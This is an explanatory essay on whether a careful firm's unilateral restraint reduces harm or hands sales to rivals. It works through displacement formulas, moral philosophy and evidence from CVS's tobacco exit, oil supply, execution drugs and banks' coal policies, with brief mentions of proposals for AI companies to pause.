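# Does restraint by one careful firm reduce harm, or does it hand the market to less careful rivals?

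## What restraint by one firm means and what to compare it with

Unilateral restraint is a firm's choice to stop, limit or delay building or selling something when neither the law nor an agreement with rivals requires it. Firms have done this with cigarettes, firearms and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). Supporters say this reduces harm. Critics reply that customers go to competitors, who may be less careful.

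In February 2014 CVS, an American drugstore chain with more than 7,600 stores, announced that it would stop selling tobacco by October. *CVS Caremark plans to stop tobacco products sales* (Felberbaum, 2014) reports that the company expected to lose about $2 billion a year in revenue, about $1.5 billion of it from tobacco and the rest from other things that smokers buy on the same visit. Walgreens, its largest competitor, kept selling cigarettes, so CVS customers could buy them there instead. Did the decision lead anyone to smoke less, or did it only change where people shopped?

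### Four forms of restraint

CVS left the market, which is the clearest form of restraint. A firm can also stay and refuse some buyers, as Walgreens and a third chain, Rite Aid, did when they raised their minimum age for buying tobacco. The minimum at both chains had been 18 (Wahba, 2019, *Why Can't Drugstores Quit Cigarettes?*), and Walgreens raised its minimum to 21 (WSVN, *Walgreens considers pulling tobacco products from shelves*).

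A firm can also set a quality threshold and sell only the versions of a product that meet it. Walgreens stopped selling e-cigarettes in 2019 amid concern about teenage use. It put them back on some shelves in early 2026, after a private equity company had bought the chain, according to Bloomberg Law's *Walgreens Starts Selling Vapes for the First Time Since 2019* (2026). The chain described its new stock as "compliant products" and pointed out that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised several vaping products since 2021, according to Tobacco Reporter's *Walgreens Begins Selling Vapes Again*. A threshold like this counts as restraint, rather than mere compliance, only where it goes further than the law. The episode also suggests that a new owner can undo a voluntary decision.

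Lastly, a firm can delay. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) proposes a delay in which one AI company stops work on more capable models and resumes if its pause does not lead others to pause.

Each form of restraint gives rivals a different opportunity. When a firm leaves the market, rivals can compete for all its customers. An age limit of 21 sends only the 18- to 20-year-olds elsewhere, and a threshold sends away only the people who want the excluded version. A delay lets rivals compete for all the firm's customers, but only for a while, so its value depends on what people do with the time.

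### The world in which the firm had carried on

To measure the effect of a chain's decision to stop selling cigarettes, researchers compare smoking after the decision with what it would have been if the chain had kept selling them, which they call the counterfactual. A fall in smoking over the following year isn't enough to credit the chain, because smoking might have fallen anyway. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so researchers estimate it, usually from places or customers that the decision hardly affected.

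Comparing tobacco sales before and after CVS stopped selling tobacco can mislead badly, because sales would probably have kept falling even if CVS had continued. Wholesale revenue from tobacco in the United States fell by 2.4% a year between 2008 and 2013, according to market research cited in the Los Angeles Times' *CVS' halt on tobacco wins praise* (2014). Anyone who looked only at drugstores would have wrongly thought that Americans were smoking more. Between 2005 and 2009, pharmacies' cigarette sales rose by 23% while total cigarette sales fell by 17%, according to the anti-smoking organisation Truth Initiative.

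The firm's other changes also matter. When CVS announced that it would stop selling cigarettes, it also announced a national programme to help people quit smoking. If its customers then smoked less, part of the decline may have been due to the programme, which CVS could have run while still selling cigarettes.

### Market share and elasticity

CVS sold about $1.5 billion of tobacco a year. Felberbaum gives total American retail sales of tobacco as $107.7 billion in 2012, so CVS's market share, or fraction of all sales, was roughly 1.4%. Even if every CVS customer had given up tobacco, the direct effect would have been a drop in national sales of about 1.4%, which is less than the decline in an ordinary year. National totals can't show whether leaving reduced harm, so researchers have to look at towns or groups of customers for whom CVS was a large part of the supply.

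Elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity that buyers demand, or that sellers supply, when the price changes by one percent. If the price of cigarettes rises by 10% and smokers buy 4% fewer, the elasticity of demand is −0.4. Economists call demand inelastic when, as here, the quantity changes by a smaller percentage than the price.

Displacement, the fraction of a firm's withdrawn sales that other suppliers replace, depends on how both buyers and rival suppliers respond. A shop that can order more cigarettes at the usual cost has very elastic supply, so it can serve the extra customers without charging more. Where rivals are short of stock or capacity, the price rises, and the elasticity of demand determines how many buyers drop out. A longer trip to the shop discourages buyers much as a higher price does. One pack-a-day smoker told the Los Angeles Times that he bought his cigarettes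 at a CVS near his home because they were cheaper there, and that he would stock up before CVS stopped selling them. When that stock ran out, he would have to pay more or smoke less.

### What people expected to happen next

In 2008, when San Francisco became the first American city to ban tobacco sales in pharmacies, Walgreens argued that the ban would drive smokers to liquor stores and petrol stations, which sell no quit-smoking products and employ no pharmacists to give advice. Walgreens was making two claims, that sales would move and that they would move to worse sellers, and these need different evidence.

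To test whether sales move to other shops, researchers need to track what the same households buy from all shops before and after the firm stops selling cigarettes, and compare them with households that never relied on the firm. Higher sales at Walgreens would not be enough evidence, since they might have risen anyway. To test whether the new sellers are worse, researchers need to know how each shop sells: what it charges, whether it checks ages, and whether it helps people to quit. Drugstores may not be better than other shops on these measures. *Ending the Sale of Tobacco in California Pharmacies* (Gordon, Corelli and colleagues, 2026), a brief supporting a statewide ban, cites research in which price promotions for cigarettes were more common in pharmacies than in any other type of tobacco retailer.

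Others expected competitors to copy CVS. The American Medical Association predicted that the decision would "spur other pharmacies to follow suit", and the White House expressed the same hope in its *Statement by the Press Secretary on CVS Health's Decision to Stop Selling* (2014). To show that this happened, we would need a list of rivals that stopped afterwards and some reason to think that they would otherwise have continued. Just counting the rivals that no longer sell tobacco isn't enough. Rite Aid was once second only to Walgreens in the number of Californian stores selling tobacco, and it now has none, but Gordon and colleagues explain that this is because it went bankrupt in 2025 and sold or closed every store. Target doesn't count as a follower either, because it stopped in 1996, before CVS did.

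A third hope was that lawmakers would act. Massachusetts, New York and Maine adopted statewide bans on tobacco in pharmacies in 2018, 2020 and 2025. Those dates are consistent with CVS having made legislation easier, but equally consistent with a campaign that began in San Francisco six years before CVS stopped selling tobacco and would have reached the states anyway. Better evidence would be legislators citing CVS in their debates, or laws passing sooner where CVS had many stores, since a chain that has given up tobacco has no sales to lose from a ban.

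These effects can happen together, but at very different speeds. A smoker can switch shops the same afternoon, while a state law may take years. A study of only the first twelve months will therefore measure the lost sales moving to rivals but miss most of any effect on legislation.

### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Philosophers debated Walgreens's reasoning long before CVS withdrew. The best-known example comes from Bernard Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, written with J. J. C. Smart. George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry, is in poor health and can't find work, and his wife's job is putting a severe strain on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. When George says he opposes such weapons, the older chemist answers that the laboratory will carry on without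 him, and that the post will certainly go to another young chemist, who has no scruples and would probably pursue the research "with greater zeal".

George is in the same position as the careful firm. The harmful work goes ahead whatever he does, and his refusal hands it to someone worse. Williams thinks a utilitarian, who judges acts only by their results, must find it obvious that George should take the job. Williams himself doubts that this could be the right answer.

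Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, is more sympathetic to judging acts by their results, but he too sees how much the excuse would permit. Governments can use it to defend selling arms to a brutal regime. Someone is always willing to work as a hired killer or torturer, so each applicant could say that refusing would change nothing. Economists have since studied the same excuse in laboratory markets.

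It also appears in arguments about AI. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, rejects a plan for the more careful AI companies to build very powerful systems as fast as they can, use their lead to make those systems safer, and release them just before less careful competitors catch up.

### Replies to the argument

People often confuse "my refusal would change little" with "my refusal would change nothing". In Glover's example against this, a hundred bandits each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, troubled by conscience, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, but the whole village goes hungry again. Glover concludes that harms too small to notice still count as fractions of the harm they add up to. The same reasoning applies to shops that stop selling cigarettes. Felberbaum puts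 the number of American smokers at about 44 million, so a withdrawal that led one in a thousand to quit would mean 44,000 fewer smokers.

This is a good answer to the objection that the difference is too small to matter, but it doesn't apply to full replacement, where the difference is zero. Derek Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, warns against giving each person a fixed share of a joint harm, and asks instead what difference the act makes compared with the alternatives. By that test alone, a shop that gives up sales prevents no harm if an equally careful rival makes all of them instead.

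Much depends on whether others fully replace the firm that holds back. Williams stipulates that replacement is certain, and he admits that an example like George's may arbitrarily cut off other courses of action. In actual markets, full replacement is seldom guaranteed. Truth Initiative's *Who sells cigarettes?* reports that shops in the states studied after CVS's exit sold 95 million fewer packs in one year, which would be unlikely if rivals had picked up every sale.

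Even if someone else fills the post, refusing it can have other effects. Glover points out that a chemist who declines is free to look for more useful research, may lower the standing of weapons work among colleagues, and can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. He also describes spirals, in which each person's choice affects how many others do the same, as when falling confidence in a currency drives away more buyers. He concedes that these effects may not be reason enough for an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects to refuse. Williams likewise dismisses the idea that George would set a precedent, because George is not a public figure. On this point the case for restraint is stronger for CVS than for George, because CVS had 7,600 stores and the president's praise.

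Some reasons for refusing don't depend on results. Williams holds that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, and that a theory with no room for this can't make sense of integrity. In one of his examples, a traveller called Jim can save nineteen of twenty captives by shooting one himself; if he declines, a soldier will kill them all. Williams insists that Jim's refusal would not *make* the soldier shoot. Glover finds this inadequate. In his view, Jim would be protecting his own moral purity while other people bore the consequences, and we can admire someone's character without agreeing with the decision it leads to.

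In 1984 Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if the harm would have happened without that act. He withdrew the claim in a 1988 draft, *What We Together Do*. In *Does Participation Matter?*, Eggleston (2009) finds an inconsistency in Parfit's treatment of whether taking part matters when it makes no difference. In the AI debate, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that people helping to make something that might kill everyone need a very good reason to continue.

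CVS's explanation was closer to Williams's view than to Glover's. Its chief executive called tobacco sales "inconsistent with our purpose", PBS reported. Press accounts said the company doubted that the move would reduce smoking. The tobacco researcher Stanton Glantz (2014), in *CVS pharamacies end the sale of cigarettes (including e-cigarettes until FDA regulation)*, thought these accounts too pessimistic. A firm that withdraws purely because it wants no part in the trade doesn't need to know what its rivals will do. But whether its withdrawal reduces harm depends on how they respond, and the evidence for that has to come from the record of particular markets, from cigarettes and payday loans to AI.

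## How much of the withdrawn supply rivals replace

For a good that is the same whoever sells it, two elasticities and a market share are enough for a rough estimate of displacement.

### The formula for an identical good

Suppose people buy Q units a week, and a careful firm with market share s withdraws q of them. Let e_d be the size of the demand elasticity, ignoring its minus sign, and let e_s be the elasticity of the rivals' supply. If the price rises by a small fraction x:

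1. Buyers cut their purchases by e_d × x × Q.
2. Rivals, who were selling (1 − s) × Q, add e_s × x × (1 − s) × Q.
3. The price stops rising once these two changes together fill the gap, so x × Q × (e_d + (1 − s)e_s) = q.

Solving the third line for x and putting the answer into the first gives the fall in total sales, as a fraction of what the firm withdrew:

e_d / (e_d + (1 − s)e_s)

Displacement, d, is the remainder:

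d = (1 − s)e_s / (e_d + (1 − s)e_s)

In a market of 1,000 units a week, with e_d = 0.5 and e_s = 2, the price rises by 0.4% if a firm so small that 1 − s is practically 1 withdraws ten units. Buyers take two fewer units and rivals sell eight more, so displacement is 80%. If the firm instead has 40% of the market and withdraws the same ten units, its rivals together have a smaller share, so the price has to rise further, by about 0.6%. Total sales then fall by 2.9 units, and displacement is about 71%.

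The formula assumes a competitive market, in which each rival takes the price as given and sells more whenever the price covers the cost of another unit. It is also a first-order approximation, accurate only for small changes. If the firm in the example withdrew its entire 40%, the formula would give a price rise of 24%, and elasticities measured on small price changes may be badly wrong for a rise that large.

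Restraint also reduces harm only if the firm gives up sales it would otherwise have made. Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023) point out in *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions* that retiring an oil field that was about to close anyway achieves nothing. They also recommend using long-run elasticities, because drivers and oil producers can't adjust much within a few months.

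### Products that differ

Most products aren't identical, and customers who lose one tend to switch to whatever is most like it. Economists describe this with the diversion ratio, the fraction of a product's lost customers who move to a particular rival product. Suppose a firm withdraws a product with 100 customers, and 50 switch to brand A, 20 switch to brand B and 30 stop buying. The diversion ratios are 0.5 for A and 0.2 for B. If everyone who switches buys as much as before, displacement is their sum, 0.7.

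Market shares can be a poor guide to these ratios, because the closest substitute may be a small brand. Temporary shortages can also mislead, because some people will wait a week for a product to come back but would switch if it were gone for good.

### Harm per unit and the break-even point

Displacement counts sales, and a firm that wants to reduce harm also needs to know how harmful each sale is. If h_c is the harm per unit of the careful firm and h_r that of the rivals who replace it, then withdrawing q units changes total harm by:

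q × (d × h_r − h_c)

Withdrawal increases total harm if d, the share of the withdrawn supply that rivals replace, is above the break-even level of h_c / h_r, the careful firm's harm per unit divided by its rivals' harm per unit. Below that level, harm falls. If rivals replace 80% of the supply, withdrawal increases harm when they are more than 1.25 times as harmful per unit as the careful firm. If they replace 71%, they would have to be more than about 1.4 times as harmful.

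When rival products differ in harmfulness, each rival's diversion ratio (the share of lost customers who switch to it) has to be multiplied by the harm its product does. For example, if 50 of 100 lost customers switch to brand A, which is twice as harmful as the withdrawn product, 20 switch to brand B, which is half as harmful, and 30 stop buying, total harm rises from 100 units to 110.

This analysis assumes that harm accumulates with each sale. A different model is needed for a single accident that would hurt every competitor and their customers, which some people fear AI could cause.

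### Oil left in the ground

Crude oil trades on a world market, so it comes close to the identical good in the formula. American officials have sometimes assumed that leaving a barrel in the ground makes no difference because another producer will replace it. In 2016 the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which leases offshore drilling areas, treated emissions from oil consumption as roughly equal whether or not it sold a new round of leases.

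Erickson (2016), in *U.S. again overlooks top CO2 impact of expanding oil supply*, traced this to the agency's decision to count only American consumption. In the agency's model, the leases would yield 8.3 billion barrels, about 7.8 billion of which would replace other supplies to the United States, nearly all of them imports. Domestic displacement is therefore about 94%. But the 7.5 billion barrels no longer imported would still be for sale elsewhere, where they would lower the price and raise consumption. The agency's own elasticities for the rest of the world, 0.45 for supply and 0.4 for demand, imply that people abroad would burn about 3.5 billion barrels more (Erickson rounds this up to 4 billion). Worldwide displacement is therefore only about half.

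Prest and colleagues reached a similar figure from a wider set of studies. They averaged 21 published estimates of demand elasticity and nine of supply elasticity, getting 0.33 and 0.42 respectively. For a small producer, the formula then gives the share of withdrawn supply that rivals replace as 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.33), or 56%. DeSmog's *'Keep It In the Ground' Approach to Fossil Fuels* (2018) quotes Erickson's rule of thumb that each barrel of American oil left undeveloped cuts world consumption by about half a barrel.

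The main weakness of these figures is that nobody has observed the replacement. If a well in New Mexico closes, no one can identify the extra half-barrel that another producer pumps in response, so the estimate depends on the accuracy of the supply and demand elasticities. Pairing the lowest published supply elasticity with the highest demand elasticity gives displacement of 32%, and the opposite pairing gives 82%, which is still well below 100%.

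Burning the fuel accounts for about three-quarters of oil's emissions whoever pumped it, which limits how much rival barrels differ in harm. Prest and colleagues estimate life-cycle emissions of 520 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent for the average barrel and 650 for a barrel from the Canadian oil sands. Break-even displacement, the share of withdrawn oil that rivals would have to replace to cancel the cut in emissions, is therefore 650/520, or 125%, for the oil sands. Displacement can't exceed 100%, so even complete replacement by average oil would reduce emissions. Withdrawing light oil, at 500 kilograms a barrel, is more likely to raise emissions. If all the replacement came from oil sands, break-even displacement would be 77%, which is within the range implied by published elasticities but above the central estimate. Prest and colleagues ran 1.53 million simulations with different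 elasticities and sources of oil, and emissions fell in nearly 99% of them.

When a producer holds back, rivals gain from the higher price even if total harm falls. The economist Severin Borenstein opposed limits on Californian oil production for this reason, while accepting that "the replacement ratio is almost certainly less than one-for-one". Erickson and Lazarus (2018) reply in *On oil imports and climate leadership* that the transfer to other producers matters much less if the world cuts its demand for oil. They may be right, but a firm or state that holds back can't be sure that demand will fall.

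Harstad (2012), in *Buy Coal! A Case for Supply-Side Environmental Policy*, proposes that a coalition of countries keep rivals from expanding by buying the foreign deposits that are barely worth exploiting and leaving them unused. The owners should sell cheaply, since they would earn little by digging. These are also the deposits that a small price rise would have brought into production. Once the coalition holds them, the remaining foreign supply no longer responds to a small price rise, so e_s falls to zero and rivals replace none of the withdrawn supply.

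This result is theoretical and includes no estimate of the cost. It also assumes that every mutually profitable sale of deposits goes ahead. Harstad acknowledges that a country that imports fuel may refuse to sell, because it would then pay the higher fuel price.

### Polluting plants under new owners

Harstad's coalition buys capacity to shut it down, whereas many companies under environmental pressure sell their dirty plants to buyers who will keep running them.

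Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025), in *Sustainability or Greenwashing*, studied 888 such sales between 2000 and 2020, covering 1,105 industrial plants. Using the US Environmental Protection Agency's inventory of toxic releases, they compared the change in releases at sold plants with the change at unsold plants, including unsold plants in the same industry and state. Releases did not fall after a sale, and the new owners did not do more to recycle or treat their waste.

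The buyers were under less scrutiny than the sellers. They were 7.9 percentage points more likely to be private companies, and less likely to have a rating for environmental and social conduct. The sellers' ratings improved, and their risk of enforcement action by the agency fell by four to eight percentage points. Many buyers were already suppliers, customers or joint-venture partners of the seller, which could make it easier for the seller to keep using the plant's output.

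In the harm formula, displacement was close to 1 because the plant kept running, and harm per unit stayed about the same, so the sale barely changed total harm. This counts against the hope that divestment would reduce pollution, but also against the fear that plants get dirtier under owners who face less scrutiny.

The main weakness is that companies choose which plants to sell, so the unsold plants are an imperfect guide to what would have happened at the sold ones without a sale. For instance, a seller might keep the plants it knows how to clean up. Duchin and colleagues checked for this and found no fall in releases at the other plants of either buyers or sellers. The data also come from the plants' own reports, and a less closely watched owner might report less fully. If enough companies refuse to own dirty plants, the resale value of those plants could drop and fewer people might build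 them. Duchin and colleagues saw no sign of this up to 2020, though they accept it could take longer to appear.

### Drugs for executions

Replacement is harder when nobody else makes the product. In January 2011 Hospira, the only American manufacturer of the anaesthetic sodium thiopental, stopped making it. Many states used the drug in lethal injections. Hospira had planned to produce it in Italy, but Italian authorities wanted proof that it would never be used in executions (Associated Press, *U.S. company discontinues key death penalty drug*, 2011). Correctional News' *Hospira Scraps Lethal Injection Drug* (2011) reports that the company had no American plant able to make the drug and said it could not stop supplies from being diverted to prisons.

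Hospira's restraint was only partly unilateral, since Italy had forced a decision. But the company had already asked Ohio not to use the drug in executions, according to Amnesty International USA, and Ohio had refused.

States first looked for thiopental abroad. Arizona and California had sought foreign suppliers during an earlier shortage in 2010, and Nebraska obtained the drug from India, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Update on Lethal Injection*. The US Food and Drug Administration told Scientific American (*Death-Row Drug Dilemma*) that it had let several shipments through without reviewing their safety, effectiveness or quality, so the replacement supply may have been worse per unit than Hospira's. Britain, one of the sources, then placed controls on exports.

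Oklahoma and Ohio instead switched to pentobarbital, a similar sedative and, in diversion-ratio terms, the closest substitute. Ohio had paid $218 for five grams of thiopental, and Pharmaceutical Processing World reports that its bill after the switch was $2,158. Then Lundbeck, which made pentobarbital, also asked Ohio to stop using it in executions. Ohio refused again, Lundbeck restricted distribution, and the state faced another shortage with 12 executions scheduled before the end of May 2013.

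In May 2016 Pfizer, which had bought Hospira the year before, tightened its controls to keep its drugs out of executions. Some states sought methods other than drugs, and Alabama carried out the first execution by nitrogen gas in January 2024.

Ohio's willingness to pay almost ten times as much suggests that price hardly affects a state's demand. When e_d is close to zero, the formula predicts nearly full displacement as long as somebody is willing to sell. The shortage of willing sellers held states back, as did the official reviews and prisoners' lawsuits that usually follow a change of drug. Displacement was probably low at first and higher once states had found a substitute. It can't be calculated from these reports, though, because they cover what states bought and don't estimate how many executions would have taken place if Hospira had kept selling the drug.

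### Banks that stopped financing coal

The best evidence of limited replacement comes from banks. Green and Vallee (2024), in *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, collected the coal policies of 82 banks and scored each policy by the share of possible coal deals it banned. Scores ranged from 0.14 for the Japanese bank MUFG to 0.93 for Barclays in Britain. The banks with policies had supplied 60% of the coal industry's debt.

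Coal companies tend to stay with the same banks, so Green and Vallee used each company's lenders from 2009 to 2013 to measure its exposure to the banks' later coal policies. They compared companies in the same country and adjusted for size. A company whose exposure was one standard deviation higher (a typical gap between companies) borrowed about 20% less a year. After 2015, its coal-fired power plants were 41% more likely to close in any given year. Green and Vallee found no sign that the more exposed companies turned to new banks without coal policies or raised more money by selling shares.

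A joint share of 60% only partly explains this. With the elasticities in the earlier example, lenders holding the other 40% would still replace 62% of a small withdrawal, so their supply must have been much less elastic than in that example. Green and Vallee point to the cost of switching banks, since a new lender has to learn what the old one knew about the borrower.

Gözlügöl (2025), in *Credit Substitution in Sustainable Finance*, is more sceptical and argues that companies can usually replace lenders who leave. Other banks may suspect hidden problems when a bank drops a single borrower, but they have no reason to when it leaves an entire industry. Gözlügöl's post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *The Challenge of Credit Substitution* (2026), gives the example of Australian coal companies, which found Japanese and Chinese lenders after domestic banks withdrew. The post also suggests that coal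 may be an exception to this pattern of replacement, because its declining prospects put off all lenders. Green and Vallee's comparison within countries makes it unlikely that decline alone produced their result, but it doesn't show that banks could have the same effect on an industry with healthy demand.

Earlier bank policies had much less effect. Haushalter, Henry and Iliev (2023) studied promises to limit lending for mountaintop-removal mining, in which companies blast away summits to reach coal, and found no meaningful change in average lending or mining. Green and Vallee think the banks didn't keep to their policies, in which case there was no withdrawn lending for rivals to replace, and the result isn't evidence of complete displacement.

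The main weakness of Green and Vallee's emissions estimate concerns what happens after a coal plant closes. Its customers still want electricity, and other power stations supply at least some of it. Green and Vallee estimated in their January 2024 draft that the policies avoided one gigaton of emissions between 2015 and 2021. That figure left out the emissions from replacement power, and a footnote suggested halving it to allow for them. The published version of *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* gives 0.62 gigatons. Lenders may therefore be hard to replace even though the product they finance is fairly easy to replace, and a firm that supplies an input needs to consider both.

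### What makes replacement easier or harder

How easily rivals can expand often matters more than market share. The table gives displacement for a small withdrawal when e_d is 0.5.

| Rivals' supply elasticity | Tiny firm | 40% share | 80% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 38% | 17% |
| 2 | 80% | 71% | 44% |
| 10 | 95% | 92% | 80% |

Even when a firm has 80% of the market, rivals replace four-fifths of what it withdraws if they can expand very easily. When expansion is harder, a tiny firm's withdrawal can still cut total sales by half the amount withdrawn.

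In the short run, rivals' supply elasticity depends mostly on spare capacity. A shop can reorder stock, but an oil company may have to drill new wells. Over several years, ease of entry matters more, because new suppliers can build the capacity that existing ones lack. Patents, licences, scarce skills and long construction times slow entry. A withdrawal can therefore work well for a year but poorly over ten, unless demand also becomes more responsive to price.

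The effect of concentration, meaning how far a few firms dominate a market, is harder to judge. A few large rivals may let the price rise instead of expanding, which makes displacement lower than the formula predicts. But a single rival with plenty of idle capacity and a very similar product can take most of the restrained firm's customers. Concentration also makes it easier for restraint to cover much of the market, because fewer firms have to join in.

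## What customers did when sellers left: cigarettes and payday loans

Because shops can easily restock cigarettes, the formula for identical goods implies that other sellers would replace at least 95% of the packs CVS stopped selling. But the formula accounts only for price. Smokers who used to buy a pack when they picked up a prescription now had to make another stop, and some may not have bothered.

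CVS stopped selling tobacco in its stores on 3 September 2014, a month earlier than it had announced. *Impact of CVS Pharmacy's Discontinuance of Tobacco Sales on Cigarette Purchasing (2012–2014)* (Polinski, Howell and colleagues, 2017) gives the most detailed account of what its customers did next. All six researchers worked for CVS at the time, and the company paid for the study and controlled the decision to publish it, so the numbers need careful reading.

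### The household panel

The market research firm IRi runs a panel of American households that scan everything they buy, at any shop. From June to August 2014, 8,952 of these households bought cigarettes. Polinski and colleagues grouped them by where they had bought cigarettes and followed them for a year. They counted a household as having stopped if it went six months without buying any.

| Where the household bought cigarettes | Households | Average packs in three months | Stopped buying | Adjusted rate of stopping |
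|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only at CVS | 185 | 13 | 31% | 1.38 |
| At CVS and other shops | 453 | 41 | 11% | 0.82 |
| Only at other shops | 8,314 | 30 | 19% | 1 (comparison) |

Before CVS stopped selling cigarettes, the CVS-only households bought less than half as many as the comparison group, and 69% bought in only one of the three months. People who seldom buy cigarettes are more likely to go six months without buying any, so the raw figures exaggerate the effect. After adjusting for how much and how often each household bought, and for income, education and similar factors, the researchers found that CVS-only households stopped buying cigarettes at 1.38 times the rate of the comparison group. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.06 to 1.81, so the true increase could be as small as 6% or as large as 81%.

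This is the source of the widely repeated figure of 38%, which is easy to misread. HuffPost's *CVS Decision To Stop Selling Cigarettes Changed Customers' Lives*, a Reuters story, reported that these smokers were "38 percent less likely to buy tobacco", which would be a much bigger change than the study found. If the adjusted figure is right, about 24% of the CVS-only households would have stopped buying anyway, and 31% did. On that estimate, the withdrawal led seven or eight households in a hundred to stop buying, or about 14 in this panel. Some of them may have kept smoking, since Troyen Brennan, CVS's chief medical officer and one of the researchers, told Reuters that they might have got cigarettes from a friend or relative.

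The researchers also compared CVS-only buyers with those of a year earlier, when CVS still sold cigarettes. This better addresses the concern that CVS-only buyers are a different kind of smoker. Within six months, 17% of the 2013 group and 27% of the 2014 group had stopped, compared with 12% of everyone else in both years. Among CVS-only households that bought three or more packs in the two months before follow-up, the share that stopped rose from 5% (3 of 60) to 25% (13 of 51), but the small counts make this rise less impressive than the percentages suggest.

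Smokers who also shopped elsewhere bought about three-quarters of the cigarettes CVS sold. This estimate multiplies households by packs in the table, using an average of 15 packs bought at CVS for this group. These smokers already knew another place to buy, and they were no more likely to stop than smokers who had never used CVS. The 14 or so extra households that stopped had been buying only about 2% of the packs CVS sold to the panel, or nearly 4% using the larger effect found among heavier buyers. If total sales fell by much more than that, the rest of the drop must have come from people who kept buying but bought less.

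### Sales across whole states

To look for that, Polinski and colleagues used sales records from drugstores, supermarkets, petrol stations and other shops. They compared 13 states where CVS had at least 15% of the pharmacy market with Colorado, Oregon and Washington, the only states in their data without a CVS. They used an interrupted time series, which fits a trend to the months before an event (32 here) and measures how far the months after it (eight here) depart from that trend. The departure can be an immediate change in the level of sales or a change in how fast they rise or fall.

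When CVS published its first results in 2015, the tobacco researcher Stanton Glantz complained to Time that the company had ignored tax rises and anti-smoking programmes in the same states (Sifferlin 2015, *Has CVS's Cigarette Ban Reduced Smoking?*). The 2017 paper adjusts for cigarette taxes, spending on tobacco control and the expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes.

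Sales fell gradually. Smokers in the 13 states bought an average of 0.14 fewer packs each than expected in the first month, 0.28 fewer in the second, and so on. Over eight months (not the full year that Truth Initiative gives), this comes to about 5.3 packs per smoker, which Polinski and colleagues calculate as 95 million packs, or 1% of sales in those states. In a second analysis of 26 states, sales fell further where CVS had a larger market share, though the confidence interval only just excludes zero.

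The first of two problems with the total is that it leaves out part of the result. The model also estimated an immediate rise of 0.52 packs per smoker per month when CVS withdrew. Because this rise was not statistically significant, the researchers set it aside and added up only the change in trend. Including it would add back about 4.2 packs over the eight months and shrink the fall from 5.3 packs to about 1.2. The rise may well be noise, but the lack of statistical significance doesn't show that it was zero, and the estimate is large enough to cancel most of the fall.

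The second problem is that the figures of 95 million packs and 1% are inconsistent. The big manufacturers sold 253.8 billion cigarettes in the United States in 2014, according to the Federal Trade Commission. That is about 8.5 billion packs in eight months, so 95 million packs would be 1.1% of national sales and well over 1% of sales in 13 states. The percentage is safer to use, because an error in the scale of the sales data would distort a count of packs but would mostly cancel out of a percentage.

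### How many sales moved to other shops

To estimate from a 1% fall how much of CVS's cigarette sales moved to other sellers, we need its share of the market. CVS put its share of the national tobacco market at 1.5% to 2%, Fox News reported, slightly above the roughly 1.4% implied by its revenue. The household panel gives a higher figure, about 3.4% of packs, but that is probably too high because all drugstores together sold less than 4% of the country's cigarettes (Medical Xpress, 2014).

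CVS had more stores than average in the 13 states, so its share of sales there was probably between 2% and 4%. If total sales fell by 1%, other shops replaced between half and three-quarters of what CVS had sold. If the early rise in sales was real, total sales fell by about 0.2%, and other shops replaced 90% to 95%.

A cigarette does the same damage whichever shop sells it, so harm would have stayed the same only if nearly all of CVS's lost sales had moved to other shops. Under any of these estimates, harm fell. Walgreens had warned that smokers would end up in shops that offer no help with quitting, but even if 90% of the lost sales moved, each sale at another shop would have to do 11% more harm than a sale at CVS to cancel the gain.

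The shops that picked up the cigarette sales also gained other business. Ali Goli and Pradeep Chintagunta studied a national pharmacy chain that dropped tobacco and found that gross store sales fell by as much as 4%, partly because smokers also started buying their milk and batteries elsewhere, according to the Foster School of Business's *Unhealthy Sales*. A firm considering restraint would therefore underestimate the cost if it counted only the revenue from the withdrawn product.

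### Estimates from outside the company

In *Tobacco-Free Pharmacies and U.S. Adult Smoking Behavior* (2020), Ali, Neff and colleagues at the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used a large telephone survey of smokers to compare counties that had at least 3.5 CVS stores per 100,000 people with counties that had none. Over two years, the rate at which smokers tried to quit rose by 2.2% more in the CVS counties (confidence interval 0.1% to 4.3%). The effect was larger in cities and absent in rural areas. The survey showed no change in the proportion of smokers who smoked every day.

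The size of this effect depends on the cutoff for counting a county as having many CVS stores. In a conference version, *The Impact of the CVS Removal of Tobacco Products on Cigarette Consumption*, Ali, Neff and colleagues (2018) took the quarter of counties with the most CVS stores for their population. They found that attempts to quit rose by 1.1 percentage points overall and by 3 points among smokers aged 65 and over, who may visit pharmacies more than most. About half of smokers try to quit each year and few succeed, so a rise in attempts need not mean that many more people quit.

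Phillips, Ahern and colleagues (2022), in *Cigarettes smoked among daily and non-daily smokers*, used a Census Bureau survey of 13,814 smokers in metropolitan areas, carried out once before CVS stopped selling tobacco and twice after. Daily smokers, who averaged 14 cigarettes a day, didn't change how much they smoked. People who smoked only on some days smoked 29% fewer cigarettes on each of those days in the cities where CVS had the largest share of pharmacies, relative to cities with no CVS. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis using the stores of Rite Aid, which had kept selling tobacco, and found no effect.

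Phillips and colleagues also report that non-daily smokers in the CVS cities smoked only about 0.4 fewer cigarettes per smoking day after the withdrawal, a fall of roughly 10% from about four. Most of the 29% gap therefore seems to come from a rise in the cities without CVS, where only about 170 of the surveyed non-daily smokers lived. The researchers had only one survey from before the withdrawal, so they couldn't check whether the two sets of cities had been following the same trend.

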